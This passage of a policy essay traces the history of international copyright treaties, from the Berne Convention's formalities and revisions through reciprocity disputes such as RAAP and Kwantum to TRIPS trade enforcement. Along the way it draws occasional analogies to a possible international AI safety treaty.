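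The gap in the second row is lawful because Article 5(3) leaves protection in the country of origin to domestic law. If a Canadian novelist publishes a book only in France, France is the book's country of origin. The novelist has the same rights there as a French author, but cannot use the Convention to demand more. In Germany, the novelist can claim both the rights of German authors and the Convention's minimum rights.

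### From many registrations to none

Bilateral treaties often required authors to register their works and deposit copies in each country. In his opening speech, Droz pointed out that authors from a country that had recently signed 25 copyright conventions might have to register and deposit a book 25 times. He called this tedious, costly and unnecessary, since other countries could accept a right that the author had properly established at home. Differing registration rules could also prevent treaties. The British delegate, Francis Adams, told the conference that Britain had recently been unable to reach an agreement with Switzerland because British law required registration and Swiss law did not.

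The delegates decided that an author who met the formalities of the country of origin would not have to repeat them elsewhere. An author seeking protection in all ten original countries would register at most once instead of ten times. On this point each country accepted the others' procedures, as in mutual recognition, though the rest of the treaty relied on national treatment.

A court might have to find out whether a foreign author had followed foreign law. The 1884 draft eased this problem by presuming that the person named as author on a book could sue over it. At Britain's request, the 1885 text let courts ask for an official certificate from the country of origin.

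The 1908 revision removed formalities for foreign works, and Article 5(2) keeps that rule today. An author who meets the conditions of nationality, residence or first publication is now protected automatically in every other member country. Patents and trademarks never gained this automatic protection. As Ricketson notes, under the Paris Convention of 1883 an inventor who files in one country has twelve months to file in others, but still has to file in each of them. A patent office has to examine whether an invention is new, which probably explains much of the difference. AI safety rules may be closer to patents in this respect wherever a regulator wants to examine a model before its release.

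### Why domestic law usually follows

A country can meet its Berne obligations while giving its own authors less protection than foreign authors. The United States, for example, requires registration before an author can sue over an American work, but cannot require it for works from other Berne countries. Ricketson suggests that a country could also give its own computer programs a shorter term, or let schools and archives use domestic works more freely than the Convention allows for foreign ones.

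Few legislatures want to explain to their own authors why foreigners have better rights. According to Ricketson, governments therefore consider whether to adopt the Berne standards at home before they join, and in the vast majority of cases domestic and foreign authors end up with the same protection. He presents this as political realism and does not count cases, but the early negotiations support him. In 1884 the Austrian and Hungarian delegates voted against the translation article because it conflicted with a new Hungarian copyright law. Hungary could have kept that law for its own authors and given foreigners the longer right, but the delegates evidently did not consider this a serious option.

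The pressure to match foreign rights can therefore improve a country's law, but it can also discourage the country from joining. Britain avoided this problem in 1886 by passing only the legislation it needed to join. Its delegates had recommended a complete reform of domestic copyright, but the conflict over Irish Home Rule dominated Parliament that year. Parliament did not overhaul domestic copyright until 1911, after the 1908 revision had raised the Convention's standards.

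This mechanism depends on domestic authors wanting the rights that foreigners have. But safety requirements impose costs on the companies they cover, so if a treaty obliged countries to apply minimum safety rules only to foreign AI developers, domestic developers would have no reason to ask for the same treatment. A safety treaty would probably have to cover domestic companies explicitly.

Copyright has one recent precedent for that, the Marrakesh Treaty, which took effect in 2016 and requires exceptions that let people make accessible copies of books for blind and visually impaired readers. These exceptions limit authors' rights, so authors would not lobby for them. The treaty requires members to write them into national copyright law, where they apply to domestic and foreign authors alike.

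### Adding rights one conference at a time

The Convention provided for later conferences to improve it, and each conference set a rough date for the next. WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986), a centenary history by the UN agency that now administers the treaty, gives the planned and actual dates. Ricketson lists the rights each revision added.

| Conference | Planned for | Held in | Main rights added for foreign authors |
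|---|---|---|---|
| Berne | | 1886 | Translation, public performance |
| Paris | 1891–1893 | 1896 | No new kind of right |
| Berlin | 1902–1906 | 1908 | Adaptation, use in films, further performance rights |
| Rome | by 1918 | 1928 | Broadcasting, moral rights |
| Brussels | 1935 | 1948 | Public recitation |
| Stockholm | | 1967 | Reproduction |

All four conferences with a planned date started late. The first two delays were short, but the world wars contributed to the later delays of ten and thirteen years. Some rights were added because of new technology, since nobody needed a film right in 1886 or a broadcasting right in 1908. Moral rights, by contrast, protect an author's personal connection to a work. They include the right to be named as its author and the right to object to harmful changes.

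Adaptation rights took longer because countries disagreed about what counted as adaptation. In 1884 France wanted the treaty to prohibit disguised copying, such as reworking a novel with a few cuts and additions. The German delegates replied that a committee of experts in their country had just found the term impossible to define, and that courts were managing without a definition. The conference left the matter to judges, and authors had no guaranteed right until 1908.

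The convention did not guarantee the right of reproduction, the oldest and most basic part of copyright, until 1967, after the other rights, probably because the founders did not need to. At Reichardt's request, the 1884 conference had agreed to admit only countries whose laws already protected authors against infringement. National treatment gave foreign authors the same right against copying as local authors, so the 1967 guarantee mostly confirmed what they already had.

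The two principles that the delegates recommended in 1884 also became obligations eventually. The Berlin revision of 1908 made the translation right last as long as copyright in the original, although members could keep the earlier rule by reservation. Sweden signed that text, even though Lagerheim had told the 1884 conference that his country could not accept equal duration under any circumstances. The minimum term became an obligation in 1948, when the Brussels revision required protection for the author's life plus fifty years. France had wanted that term in 1884, but it was twenty years longer than the one the delegates recommended.

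This is good evidence for the Swiss prediction that a loose union would become more uniform, but weaker evidence that the union caused the change. Authors' groups were also lobbying at home, and countries that once imported most of their books had begun to export more. The Convention did give authors' groups a text that governments had already discussed and regular occasions to press for stronger rights.

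Membership grew slowly at first, reaching 76 in 1986, a century after the signing. It rose to 176 by 2018 and is 182 today. More than half of the growth came in the last forty years, much of it after trade agreements began to require the Berne rules.

### A bureau that could publish but not command

The Convention created a small permanent office, the International Bureau, supervised by the Swiss government. The Bureau collected and published information on copyright law, carried out studies, answered members' questions and produced a periodical in French. It also helped the host government prepare each revision conference. Its director could speak at these conferences but not vote.

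The Bureau was cheap to run, costing 23,506 Swiss francs in 1888, which the ten member countries split. Each country chose its own contribution class. Britain, France, Germany and Italy chose the highest and paid 3,650 francs each, while Luxembourg and Tunisia chose the lowest and paid 438 francs each. From the start the Bureau shared its staff with the bureau of the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks, and in 1970 the combined organization became the secretariat of WIPO.

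The Bureau mainly provided information. Its monthly *Le Droit d'auteur* began in January 1888 and appeared without interruption through both world wars. By 1986 the Bureau had gathered more than 10,000 legal texts from about 120 countries, many in translation. Governments could look up how other countries treated photographs or broadcasts, which had not been easy when Droz's staff had to compile a comparison of the world's copyright laws for the 1884 conference.

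The Bureau could not order a country to change its law, or even rule that a law broke the treaty. WIPO reports that copyright organizations occasionally suggested that its director examine whether national laws complied, but the Convention did not allow this without a direct instruction from the member states' Assembly. The Assembly had existed only since 1970, and by 1986 nobody had asked it to judge a member's law. Its counterpart for patents and trademarks had gone slightly further in 1985, when it expressed for the first time "a view" on the correct interpretation of a provision.

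The union therefore grew for a century without a central authority to enforce its rules. Members still had some protection against each other's failures, because a foreign author could sue in a country's courts under that country's law. This helped authors much more when a copier broke a law than when the legislature had failed to pass one.

### What stayed national

After more than a century of revisions, the members share a list of minimum rights, a minimum term and a ban on formalities for foreign works. Ricketson calls the term and the ban on formalities "immovable obstacles" to copyright reform, since a country that regretted either could not change it for foreign works on its own. Shared AI rules could be just as hard to correct, and the risk of mistakes would be greater if they were written while the technology is changing quickly.

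Other questions remain largely a matter of national law. The 1884 delegates never tried to regulate contracts between authors and publishers. Countries still decide much about how original a work must be, whether it must exist in fixed form, and when an online service is liable for its users' copying. They can also protect works for longer than the minimum term, and some do.

Exceptions to copyright vary the most between countries. The Convention requires only one, for quotation. It permits compulsory licences for some broadcasts and music recordings, which let a user pay a fee instead of getting the author's consent. For other kinds of copying, Article 9(2), also from 1967, lets each country create exceptions that pass a three-step test. An exception must cover "certain special cases", not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate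 interests.

Two legislatures can apply this test to the same activity and reach different results. One might let schools copy a chapter for free, while another requires a licence. The British approach of 1885, which left extracts for teaching to national law, has thus outlasted the detailed rule Germany had insisted on. It also left room for countries to disagree about AI training, because they all now recognise the right to reproduce a work but differ on the exceptions that might allow a developer to copy it without permission.

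## Reciprocity conditions that survived within copyright treaties

Members of the Berne Convention accept national treatment for the main rights, such as copying and translation, because nearly all of them grant those rights. They have been less willing to accept it when only some countries recognize a right, because those countries would pay royalties to countries that don't and receive none back. Berne therefore allows reciprocity for the length of copyright, useful objects with artistic designs, and royalties on the resale of art. A separate treaty on recorded music allows reciprocity for broadcasting fees.

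### Exceptions to equal treatment

In some countries, painters and sculptors receive a share of the price each time a dealer or auction house resells one of their works. Article 14ter of Berne makes this royalty optional for members, and artists can claim it abroad only if their own country's law also allows it. The EU's royalty is 4 percent of the first 50,000 euros and 3 percent of the next 150,000. When a Paris gallery resells a canvas for 100,000 euros, the painter receives 3,500 euros if French but nothing if American, because the United States has no national resale royalty. If France paid American artists anyway, French artists would still receive nothing from American resales.

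Article 2(7) of the Berne Convention covers applied art, such as chairs, lamps and jewellery. Some countries protect these objects by copyright, while others rely on design rights, which are usually shorter and often require registration. If the country of origin protects a chair only as a design, other members need only give it the protection they give designs. A member with no special law for designs must protect the chair as an artistic work.

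Money only partly explains this exception. Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Kwantum v Vitra* (2024), wrote that national laws on applied art differed so widely that the Berne Convention's members could not agree on common rules. Reciprocity let them sign a treaty without settling how to protect applied art.

The Rome Convention of 1961 protects performers, record producers and broadcasters. Under Article 12, a radio station or bar that plays a commercially released record owes a single fee to the performers, the producer or both. Article 16 lets a country refuse this duty altogether or exclude certain uses. A country can also declare that it will pay for another member's records only to the extent, and for as long as, that member pays for records from the declaring country. It cannot, however, reduce its payments merely because the other country pays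 producers and not performers.

The United States never joined the Rome Convention, but it belongs to the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996, which contains a similar fee. It filed a reservation limiting the fee to certain digital uses, so American radio stations owe performers nothing for an ordinary broadcast. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Recorded Artists Actors Performers Ltd v Phonographic Performance (Ireland) Ltd* (2020), usually called *RAAP*, that one country's reservation automatically reduces what other members owe its nationals by the same amount, so they don't have to file anything in response.

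### One opera with two expiry dates

The comparison of terms, which dates from the 1884 conference, survives in Article 7(8) of the Berne Convention. It caps a foreign work's term of protection at the term in its country of origin, unless the host country decides otherwise.

Giacomo Puccini died in November 1924. By the 1980s, German copyright lasted seventy years after an author's death and Italian copyright fifty-six. *La Bohème*, first published in Italy, therefore became free to perform in Germany at the end of 1980, while German law protected German works by authors who died that same year as Puccini until the end of 1994. The table also shows what would have happened if Puccini had first published the opera in Germany.

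| Country of first publication | Protected in Italy until the end of | Protected in Germany until the end of, without the comparison | Protected in Germany until the end of, with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1980 | 1994 | 1980 |
| Germany | 1980 | 1994 | 1994 |

A foreign work gets the host country's term or its country of origin's term, whichever is shorter, counted from the author's death. The German work gets no more than fifty-six years in Italy, because Italy gives no work more than that.

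If Italy had lengthened its term to seventy years, its composers would have gained fourteen more years of German royalties (*x* in the earlier library example). But Italian theatres would also have had to pay German composers for fourteen more years (*m*). The comparison of terms therefore encourages longer terms mainly in countries whose old works still sell well abroad.

### Chip designs, 1984 to 1987

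The United States deliberately tried to use reciprocity as leverage in the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Manufacturers build a chip in layers, using a patterned mask to determine where each layer goes. A competitor could copy these patterns from a finished chip for much less than the design had cost. Congress gave designers ten years of protection but let competitors study a chip and use what they learned in an original design.

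Early bills would have put chip designs under copyright, but Congress created a separate right that no existing treaty covered. Goldberg (1993), in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*, considers this a weakness because existing copyright treaties could have extended the protection abroad. The separate right also left the United States free to demand something in return for protecting foreign designs.

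The Act offered foreign companies two main ways to qualify through their governments' conduct. The president could admit a country that gave American designs national treatment or protection equivalent to the Act's. Alternatively, the Secretary of Commerce could grant temporary protection to companies from a country that was still working on a law. PolicyRisk's *§914 International Transitional Provisions*, a copy of the statute with its legislative history, lists three requirements:

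- The country was making good-faith efforts and reasonable progress towards a treaty or a suitable law.
- Its companies were not copying or selling stolen designs.
- The order would promote the Act's purposes and good relations between countries.

The Act became law on 8 November 1984, and the Secretary's power was due to expire three years later. Japan passed a chip law in May 1985. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a directive in December 1986 and told its members to put it into effect by 7 November 1987, one day before the Secretary's power would end.

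Congress renewed the power that November and declared that it had produced "substantial and positive legislative developments in foreign countries". This is weak evidence by itself, since Congress was justifying an extension of its own policy. The European deadline is stronger evidence because European governments chose it themselves, most likely to keep their companies' protection in the United States.

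Other governments also had their own reasons to act. By the mid-1980s Japanese manufacturers were among the world's leading chip makers and had designs to protect at home. If the American law is a guide, a government could also satisfy the United States without greatly restricting its own manufacturers. Goldberg reports that American companies brought few lawsuits under the Act, and that many in the industry saw its allowance for reverse engineering as "the exception that swallows the rule". The American condition probably explains when these laws appeared better than why countries wanted them.

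Countries seem to have gained recognition mostly through the temporary route. When Goldberg wrote, no president had admitted a country under the permanent route. Temporary recognition rewarded a government while its legislature was still drafting a law, and the Secretary could withdraw it if progress stopped. A country that wanted to encourage foreign AI safety laws could use the same design.

### The treaty that chip producers refused

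A general agreement was supposed to replace country-by-country recognition. Governments concluded a treaty on chip designs under WIPO in Washington in May 1989, but it never took effect. A year later, only eight countries had signed it: China, Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, India, Liberia, Yugoslavia and Zambia. The United States, Japan and the European Community did not join.

The United States objected that the treaty's eight-year term was too short, that governments could license a design without its owner's consent, and that the terms were too lenient for companies that went on selling copied chips they had bought in good faith. Goldberg blames developing countries hostile to intellectual property in general for a text that no major chip producer could support.

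Reciprocity may have contributed to the failure too. The American reciprocity condition had already led the main producing countries to pass laws covering one another's chips by 1989, so they had much less need to compromise and lost little by rejecting a weaker treaty. Countries that mostly bought chips had little reason to accept a stronger one. The chip rules in TRIPS, a later trade agreement, did adopt most of the Washington text, with a longer term of protection.

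### Twenty more years of American copyright

In 1993 EU members agreed on a common copyright term of the author's life plus seventy years, to apply from July 1995. They made the comparison of terms compulsory for works by non-EU authors, although a member could keep an existing commitment such as Germany's 1892 treaty with the United States. Copyright in newer American works then lasted for the author's life plus fifty years, so across most of the EU an American novelist's heirs would lose protection twenty years before the heirs of a European who died on the same day.

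In 1995, members of Congress introduced bills to add twenty years to the copyright term, and the extension became law in October 1998. This timing fits the idea that Europe's condition caused the change. Supporters in Congress also said they wanted Americans to receive the longer European term, and the Supreme Court cited that aim when it upheld the law in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* in 2003.

American companies had domestic reasons to want the same law. The first Mickey Mouse cartoons, from 1928, would have lost their copyright at the end of 2003, but the extension protected them for another twenty years. For older works and those that companies owned from the start, Congress lengthened the fixed term from 75 to 95 years. These terms still did not match Europe's, as Justice Breyer pointed out in his dissent in *Eldred*, but each year added at home could keep a film protected for longer in Europe,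 up to the European limit.

Canada and Japan offer a better test because the same European rule applied to their authors. Both countries kept a term of life plus fifty years for more than two decades. Japan changed its term in 2018 and Canada in 2022, both while carrying out new trade agreements. They most likely differed from the United States because only the United States sold far more films, music and books abroad than it bought, which made its *x* large compared with its *m*.

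### The database right that Congress did not copy

The EU used a similar condition in its 1996 Database Directive and got a different result. Five years earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Feist v. Rural* that an ordinary telephone directory was not original enough for copyright. The directive created a separate fifteen-year right for anyone who invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents. Because this right was not copyright, Berne did not oblige the EU to extend it to foreigners. The directive reserved it for EU nationals, residents and companies. Others could receive it only through an agreement with the EU, and only if their countries offered comparable protection.

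Europe's reciprocity condition may have put database protection on Congress's agenda, but it did not lead to a statute. A member of Congress introduced a database bill within three months of the directive, and supporters of such bills cited the risk that American databases would go unprotected in Europe. The House passed one in 1998, but it did not become law, and the last serious attempt failed in 2004.

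Scientists, libraries and companies that reused data opposed the bills, and some lawyers doubted that Congress still had the constitutional power to protect collections of facts after *Feist*. A database right would have raised costs for a much larger group, most of them American, than the small number of manufacturers affected by the chip law, which left reverse engineering legal.

American publishers also had less to gain than one would expect from the European rule. A company could qualify through a genuine European subsidiary without a change in American law, so *x* was smaller for the large publishers that were best able to lobby. The American database industry was already the world's largest without the right. When the Commission evaluated the directive in 2005, it found no proven effect on the production of databases in Europe, which gave Congress even less reason to try again.

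These cases suggest that reciprocity works best on governments that are already close to adopting a law. It can change a legislature's timetable or let a domestic campaign argue that the law would also bring benefits abroad. It has much less effect when a large group at home would lose from the law. The same limit would probably apply if a government offered market access in exchange for strict AI safety rules.

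### No reciprocity between EU nationals

Inside the EU, judges have removed reciprocity almost entirely. The British singer Phil Collins tried to stop a German company from selling a CD of a concert he gave in the United States, recorded without his consent. German law gave German performers this right wherever they had performed, but foreign performers could not use it for concerts outside Germany.

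The European Court of Justice's *Phil Collins* (1993) held that Germany had to treat performers from other member states the same as its own. The court rejected the defendant company's argument that discrimination by nationality was justified because national laws differed and some members had not joined the Rome Convention. It also allowed authors and performers to rely on the rule directly in national courts, without waiting for the German parliament to amend the statute.

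The European Court of Justice applied this principle to Puccini in *Ricordi* (2002). A state theatre in Wiesbaden had staged *La Bohème* in the 1993–94 and 1994–95 seasons, and the Italian publisher Ricordi claimed that the theatre needed permission until the end of 1994. The comparison of terms would have ended German protection in 1980. The Court refused to let Germany apply it to an author from another member state, even though Puccini had died more than thirty years before the European Economic Community existed.

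Equal treatment was easier for EU members to accept than it would be for most groups of countries. Their shared court could enforce the rule on all of them at once. By 1993 they were also harmonizing copyright terms and performers' rights, so a member that paid foreigners more than its own nationals received abroad could expect the gap to shrink.

### Outsiders after RAAP and Kwantum

Until 2020, several EU countries, including Ireland, still required reciprocity from performers outside Europe. In Ireland, the collecting society PPI collected fees from bars and broadcasters on behalf of record producers and passed part of the money to RAAP, the collecting society for performers. This arrangement was prone to disputes. Irish law gave no share to performers from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) unless they lived or had recorded there.

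The Irish government could make an exception for countries that adequately protected Irish performers, but it had never done so. PPI defended the law as reciprocity, because Irish performers had only a very limited right to payment under American law. When Ireland withheld an American performer's share, however, the record's producer kept the whole fee, so the money did not go to Irish performers.

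In September 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against this system. It agreed that the 1996 treaty did not oblige Europe to pay Americans in full, given the American reservation. But the EU directive on these fees did not distinguish by nationality, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, allowing only a clear and precise law to limit such a right. An American notice to WIPO did not meet that standard, because an American performer could not determine from it how much Europe would pay.

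The Court added that only the EU legislature could set a limit, because the EU had harmonized the fee. The judges accepted fair competition in the music business as a legitimate reason for such a limit. They also held that only the EU, not individual member states, could negotiate new reciprocal agreements on these fees with other countries. Valk objects in *The CJEU’s Unintelligible Impairment of the Financial Health of EU Performers* that the ruling effectively left member states no autonomy over reciprocity.

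The Court extended this reasoning to applied art in October 2024. The case concerned a dining chair that the American designers Charles and Ray Eames created for a 1948 competition. Vitra, a Swiss manufacturer that holds the rights, sued Kwantum, a Dutch and Belgian chain of shops, for selling a similar "Paris chair". A court in The Hague ruled for Kwantum, but an appeal court ruled for Vitra. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the Court whether the Netherlands could still apply Berne's reciprocity clause to an American chair.

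The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state could not apply Berne's reciprocity condition to applied art. A 2001 directive gives authors control over copying and distribution in the EU regardless of a work's origin, and it contains no reciprocity condition for applied art. Kwantum also argued that Belgium's Berne commitments should take priority because they were older than the EU's founding treaty. The court answered that Berne permits reciprocity for applied art but does not require it, so Belgium could obey EU law without breaking the Convention. A chair must still be original enough to count as a work, which the national court decides.

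For people and works from outside Europe, the EU now has reciprocity only where its own legislature has written it down.

| Subject | Treaty provision that allows reciprocity | EU rule for outsiders in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of copyright | Berne, Article 7(8) | Members must apply it |
| Resale royalty | Berne, Article 14ter(2) | Members must apply it |
| Applied art | Berne, Article 2(7) | Members may not apply it |
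| Fees for playing recorded music | Rome, Article 16; the 1996 treaty, Articles 4(2) and 15(3) | Members may not apply it |

By agreeing on common rules among themselves, the member states have lost a power that international treaties still give them. Something similar could happen with AI. Once the EU has harmonized a safety duty, a single member probably cannot relax it for developers from a friendly country or tighten it for those from an uncooperative one.

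### The Commission considers reciprocity again

The *RAAP* ruling quickly shifted money away from Europeans. IMPALA's *European music performers and producers to lose millions every year* (2023) estimates that they lose 125 million euros a year. IMPALA represents independent music companies, so it has an interest in a high figure, but governments also support its complaint. In a *Joint letter regarding the need for a legislative proposal* (2024), Pierre-Yves Dermagne of Belgium and ministers from Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the Commission to restore reciprocity. They warned that *Kwantum* could severely weaken the EU's bargaining power.

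The Commission has moved slowly. It announced a study of *RAAP* in July 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Copyrights, European Commission is examining principle of reciprocity* (2021). Four years later, Virkkunen (2025) replied for the Commission in *Parliamentary question* that it was still assessing its options. In May 2026 the Commission named material reciprocity for recorded music as a possible measure, Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*.

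A further consultation closed on 3 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. The Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a section on recordings by people from outside the EU but none on applied art. It also covers generative AI, where any new payment for training would raise the same choice between equal treatment and reciprocity.

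IMPALA's *European artist and label groups support EC action* (2026) asks the EU to let each member state choose between reciprocity and national treatment. This would suit countries with different traditions, but it would weaken reciprocity as leverage, because Americans would keep collecting fees in every member state that chose national treatment. It would also bring back the differences between member states that the judges in *Kwantum* wanted to avoid, so the EU legislature would have to permit them explicitly.

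Opponents question whether the plan is lawful and whom it would hurt. European Pirates' *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026) calls on the Commission to publish an analysis of the plan's compatibility with TRIPS and its effect on performers. The legal objection looks fairly weak, because TRIPS requires equal treatment of performers only for the rights it provides, and those do not include a fee for playing records. The concern about performers is harder to dismiss. If Europe withholds fees from American musicians and Congress does not respond, those musicians lose income because of a law they did not write and many of them want to change.

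IMPALA's best evidence that reciprocity works is Japan, which recently gave performers and record companies a right to payment when shops and other businesses play their music in public. Japanese artists can now collect fees abroad that reciprocity rules had denied them. This order of events is consistent with IMPALA's claim, but IMPALA does not show that the prospect of foreign income persuaded Japanese legislators. In the United States, AM and FM stations still do not pay performers for playing their records, even though several European countries withheld these fees from American performers for years before 2020.

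## Non-members, blocked revisions and trade enforcement

Some of the world's largest countries stayed out of the Berne Convention for more than a hundred years. The United States joined in 1989, China in 1992 and Russia in 1995. Members also had trouble changing the text, because one opposing vote could block a revision, and they had no practical way to make a government keep its promises. Governments tried a different remedy for each problem, and the trade policy remedy changed the most laws.

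### The back door to Berne

The US Act of 1891 protected foreign books only if printers typeset them in America. Over the next sixty years, members of the Berne Convention dropped formalities and settled on a long minimum term, while the United States still required a copyright notice and granted a fixed term that the owner had to renew. Congress would have had to rewrite much of the statute to join the Convention.

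American publishers used the Convention anyway, because a work qualified if it was first published in a member country. A New York publisher could bring out a novel in Toronto or London on the same day as in New York and claim protection throughout the union. The 1948 revision made this easier by treating two editions as simultaneous if they appeared within thirty days of each other. Publishing abroad still cost money, and a court might decide that a handful of copies in a Toronto shop did not amount to publication.

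In 1884 one of the German delegates warned that protecting authors from non-member states would reward those states for staying out. The American case mostly supports this. American publishers could get most of Berne's benefits abroad, while British novelists still had to satisfy the American typesetting rule. Canadian printers, who lost work to that rule, were especially resentful. In 1914 the members adopted a protocol that let a member restrict protection for authors from any non-member state that did not adequately protect the member's own authors. Members rarely used it, perhaps because publishers in London and Toronto profited from the simultaneous editions.

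In 1952, governments adopted the Universal Copyright Convention, a weaker treaty than Berne that the United States could accept. They adopted it in Geneva under UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, and it took effect in 1955. Like Berne, it required national treatment, but it set much lower requirements for members' own laws.

| | Berne, 1948 text | Universal Copyright Convention, 1952 |
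|---|---|---|
| Formalities for foreign works | None | A notice with the © symbol, the owner's name and the year is enough |
| Usual minimum term | Life plus 50 years | Life plus 25 years, or 25 years from publication |
| Translation | Author's exclusive right for the full term | A member may license a translation after seven years if none has appeared in its language |

Berne members worried that some of them would leave for the easier treaty, so the negotiators added a safeguard. If a country left Berne after 1950, the new convention would give works originating there no protection in any Berne country. The departing country's authors therefore stood to lose all treaty protection in the Berne countries, which included most of the large book markets outside the United States, rather than just exchange strong protection for weaker.

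The Universal Copyright Convention brought the United States into a worldwide copyright treaty 34 years before it joined Berne. The convention may also have delayed US entry into Berne, because it gave American authors protection in most of the countries that mattered to them. American law moved closer to Berne in stages. A 1976 statute adopted a term of life plus fifty years, the typesetting rule expired in 1986, and in 1988 Congress made the copyright notice optional. By then the United States was exporting large amounts of film, music and software, and American officials who pressed other governments for stronger copyright found it awkward that their own country had not joined the main treaty.

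### One vote against

Any change to Berne's substantive rules requires a unanimous vote. Ricketson points out that only votes cast count under the current wording, so a government that dislikes a proposal can abstain without blocking it. The 1886 text was probably stricter, since it required the consent of every member.

Unanimity becomes much harder as a union grows. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members. That is 90 percent for the original ten members, 70 percent for the 35 members of 1948, and 16 percent for today's 182. Real governments negotiate beforehand and influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the trend. They also understate the difficulty in one respect, because later members had less in common with the founders.

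By the time of the Stockholm conference in 1967, many former colonies had recently become independent, and some had remained in the Berne Union, which France, Belgium or Britain had brought them into. They imported most of their textbooks and wanted cheaper access to them. The conference adopted a Protocol that would have let developing countries shorten the copyright term and issue compulsory licences for translation, reproduction and broadcasting.

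No member openly opposed the Protocol at the conference, but afterwards several developed countries, mainly in Europe, refused to accept it. Ricketson suspects that large publishers drove much of this resistance. Because the Protocol was part of the new text, those governments could not accept the other improvements without it, and the substantive provisions of the Stockholm text never took effect. The right of reproduction and the three-step test, both agreed in 1967, had to wait for the next revision. The unanimous vote was not enough to bring these provisions into force because each government could still decline to ratify them.

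Developing countries could have left the Berne Union, but the safeguard in the Universal Copyright Convention penalized countries that did. In 1971 governments revised both conventions together in Paris. The United States, which was still outside Berne but was a leading member of the Universal Copyright Convention, helped arrange the compromise. The compromise replaced the Protocol with a much narrower Appendix and relaxed the safeguard for developing countries. No country left Berne over the dispute.

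The Appendix allows compulsory licences for translation and reproduction, but only through a long procedure. A developing country must first notify WIPO that it intends to use the Appendix, and renew the notice every ten years. A local publisher can then get a licence only if the copyright owner refuses its request for permission or cannot be found. Translations must be for teaching, scholarship or research, and reprints must be for systematic instruction. The publisher must pay a normal royalty and generally cannot export copies.

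There are also waiting periods. If a physics textbook was published in English in January 2020, a publisher who wants to translate it into Swahili has to wait one year, because Swahili is not in general use in any developed country, and then nine more months in case the owner produces a translation. The earliest possible date is October 2021. For a translation into French or Spanish, the wait is three and a half years. A publisher can reprint the textbook in English after three years, though the wait for a reprint is ordinarily five years, and seven for novels and poetry. The owner can end a licence by selling a comparable edition at a normal local price.

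The Appendix's licensing procedure was probably too slow and expensive to be of much use. Most developing countries never filed the notice it requires, and publishers have obtained very few licences. The threat of a licence may have persuaded foreign publishers to offer cheap local editions, but only in the countries that had filed, because a foreign publisher had no licence to fear elsewhere.

The underlying disagreement continued into 2004, when Argentina and Brazil proposed a "Development Agenda" for WIPO that strongly resembled the demands of 1967 (Yu, 2004, *Currents and Crosscurrents in the International Intellectual Property Regime*). Berne's members held six revision conferences in the 85 years before the 1971 revision, but they have not revised its substantive rules since. According to Ricketson, the Stockholm conference convinced many people that reopening the text was too dangerous.

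Berne allows groups of members to raise protection through separate agreements, such as the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty, which added rights for the internet. Lowering protection below Berne's minimum requires every member to agree. In an example from Ricketson, 26 members would violate Berne if they agreed to protect each other's computer programs for only 25 years, but they could lawfully agree to protect each other's poetry for a hundred years after the poet's death.

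### Copyright enters the trade talks

Article 33 of the Berne Convention lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice in a dispute over the treaty, unless the other has opted out. No member has ever brought such a case.

In the 1980s the United States and other exporters of copyright works wanted stronger rules than they could get at WIPO, so they moved the subject to the world trade talks then under way, where they could offer something in return. *The Harmonization Myth in International Intellectual Property Law* (Rajec, 2020) describes how developing countries accepted higher standards for copyright and patents in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and other goods. The United States also applied pressure through its Special 301 reports, which named countries with weak protection and could lead to trade sanctions.

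This changes the calculation for a country that imports books. In the earlier example, mutual copyright cost country A $205,000 a year. A would still sign if better access to B's market for shirts were worth more than that, or if B threatened tariffs that would cost A more.

The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, which governments signed in 1994 as part of the treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires every WTO member to follow Berne's main rules, except those on moral rights. Members must also protect computer programs by copyright and give copyright owners effective ways to enforce their rights under national law.

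TRIPS also added most-favoured-nation treatment. National treatment requires a country to treat foreigners at least as well as its own citizens, but it does not stop the country from favouring one group of foreigners over another. In 1986, South Korea settled a trade dispute by promising to protect some older American works and inventions, but did not offer Europeans the same protection. The European Community retaliated by suspending Korea's tariff preferences. Under TRIPS, Korea would have to extend such a promise to all WTO members. TRIPS exempts the reciprocity that Berne and the Rome Convention allow, so countries can still require reciprocity for the resale royalty and apply the comparison of terms.

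Most-favoured-nation treatment also gives bilateral deals a wider effect. Rajec quotes the legal scholar Graeme Dinwoodie's observation that the United States can fairly easily obtain a list of copyright commitments from a single country, which the clause then makes multilateral in practice. The other members benefit without taking part in the negotiations.

Enforcement changed the most under the WTO. If consultations fail, a government can ask for a panel, usually of three experts, to decide whether another member has broken the rules. The members adopt the panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A ruling can therefore become binding with the support of only one member, unlike a Berne revision, which a single objection can stop. If the losing government does not comply within a reasonable time, it can offer compensation. Otherwise the winner can ask permission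 to withdraw trade benefits equal to the harm it suffers.

### Music in American bars

The best test of this system for copyright began with a complaint by the Irish society that collects royalties for songwriters. American law exempted many bars, restaurants and shops from paying for the music they played from radio and television. Congress had widened this exemption, Section 110(5) of the Copyright Act, in October 1998, in the same statute that lengthened American copyright by twenty years to match Europe. Restaurant owners had enough influence to hold up the longer term until they got the wider exemption, which moved American law further from Berne.

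The exemption had two parts. Subparagraph (A) covered small businesses that used a single receiver of the kind found in homes. Subparagraph (B) covered any restaurant or bar under 3,750 square feet (about 350 square metres) and any shop under 2,000. Larger businesses also qualified if they had no more than six loudspeakers and four televisions and met certain other limits.

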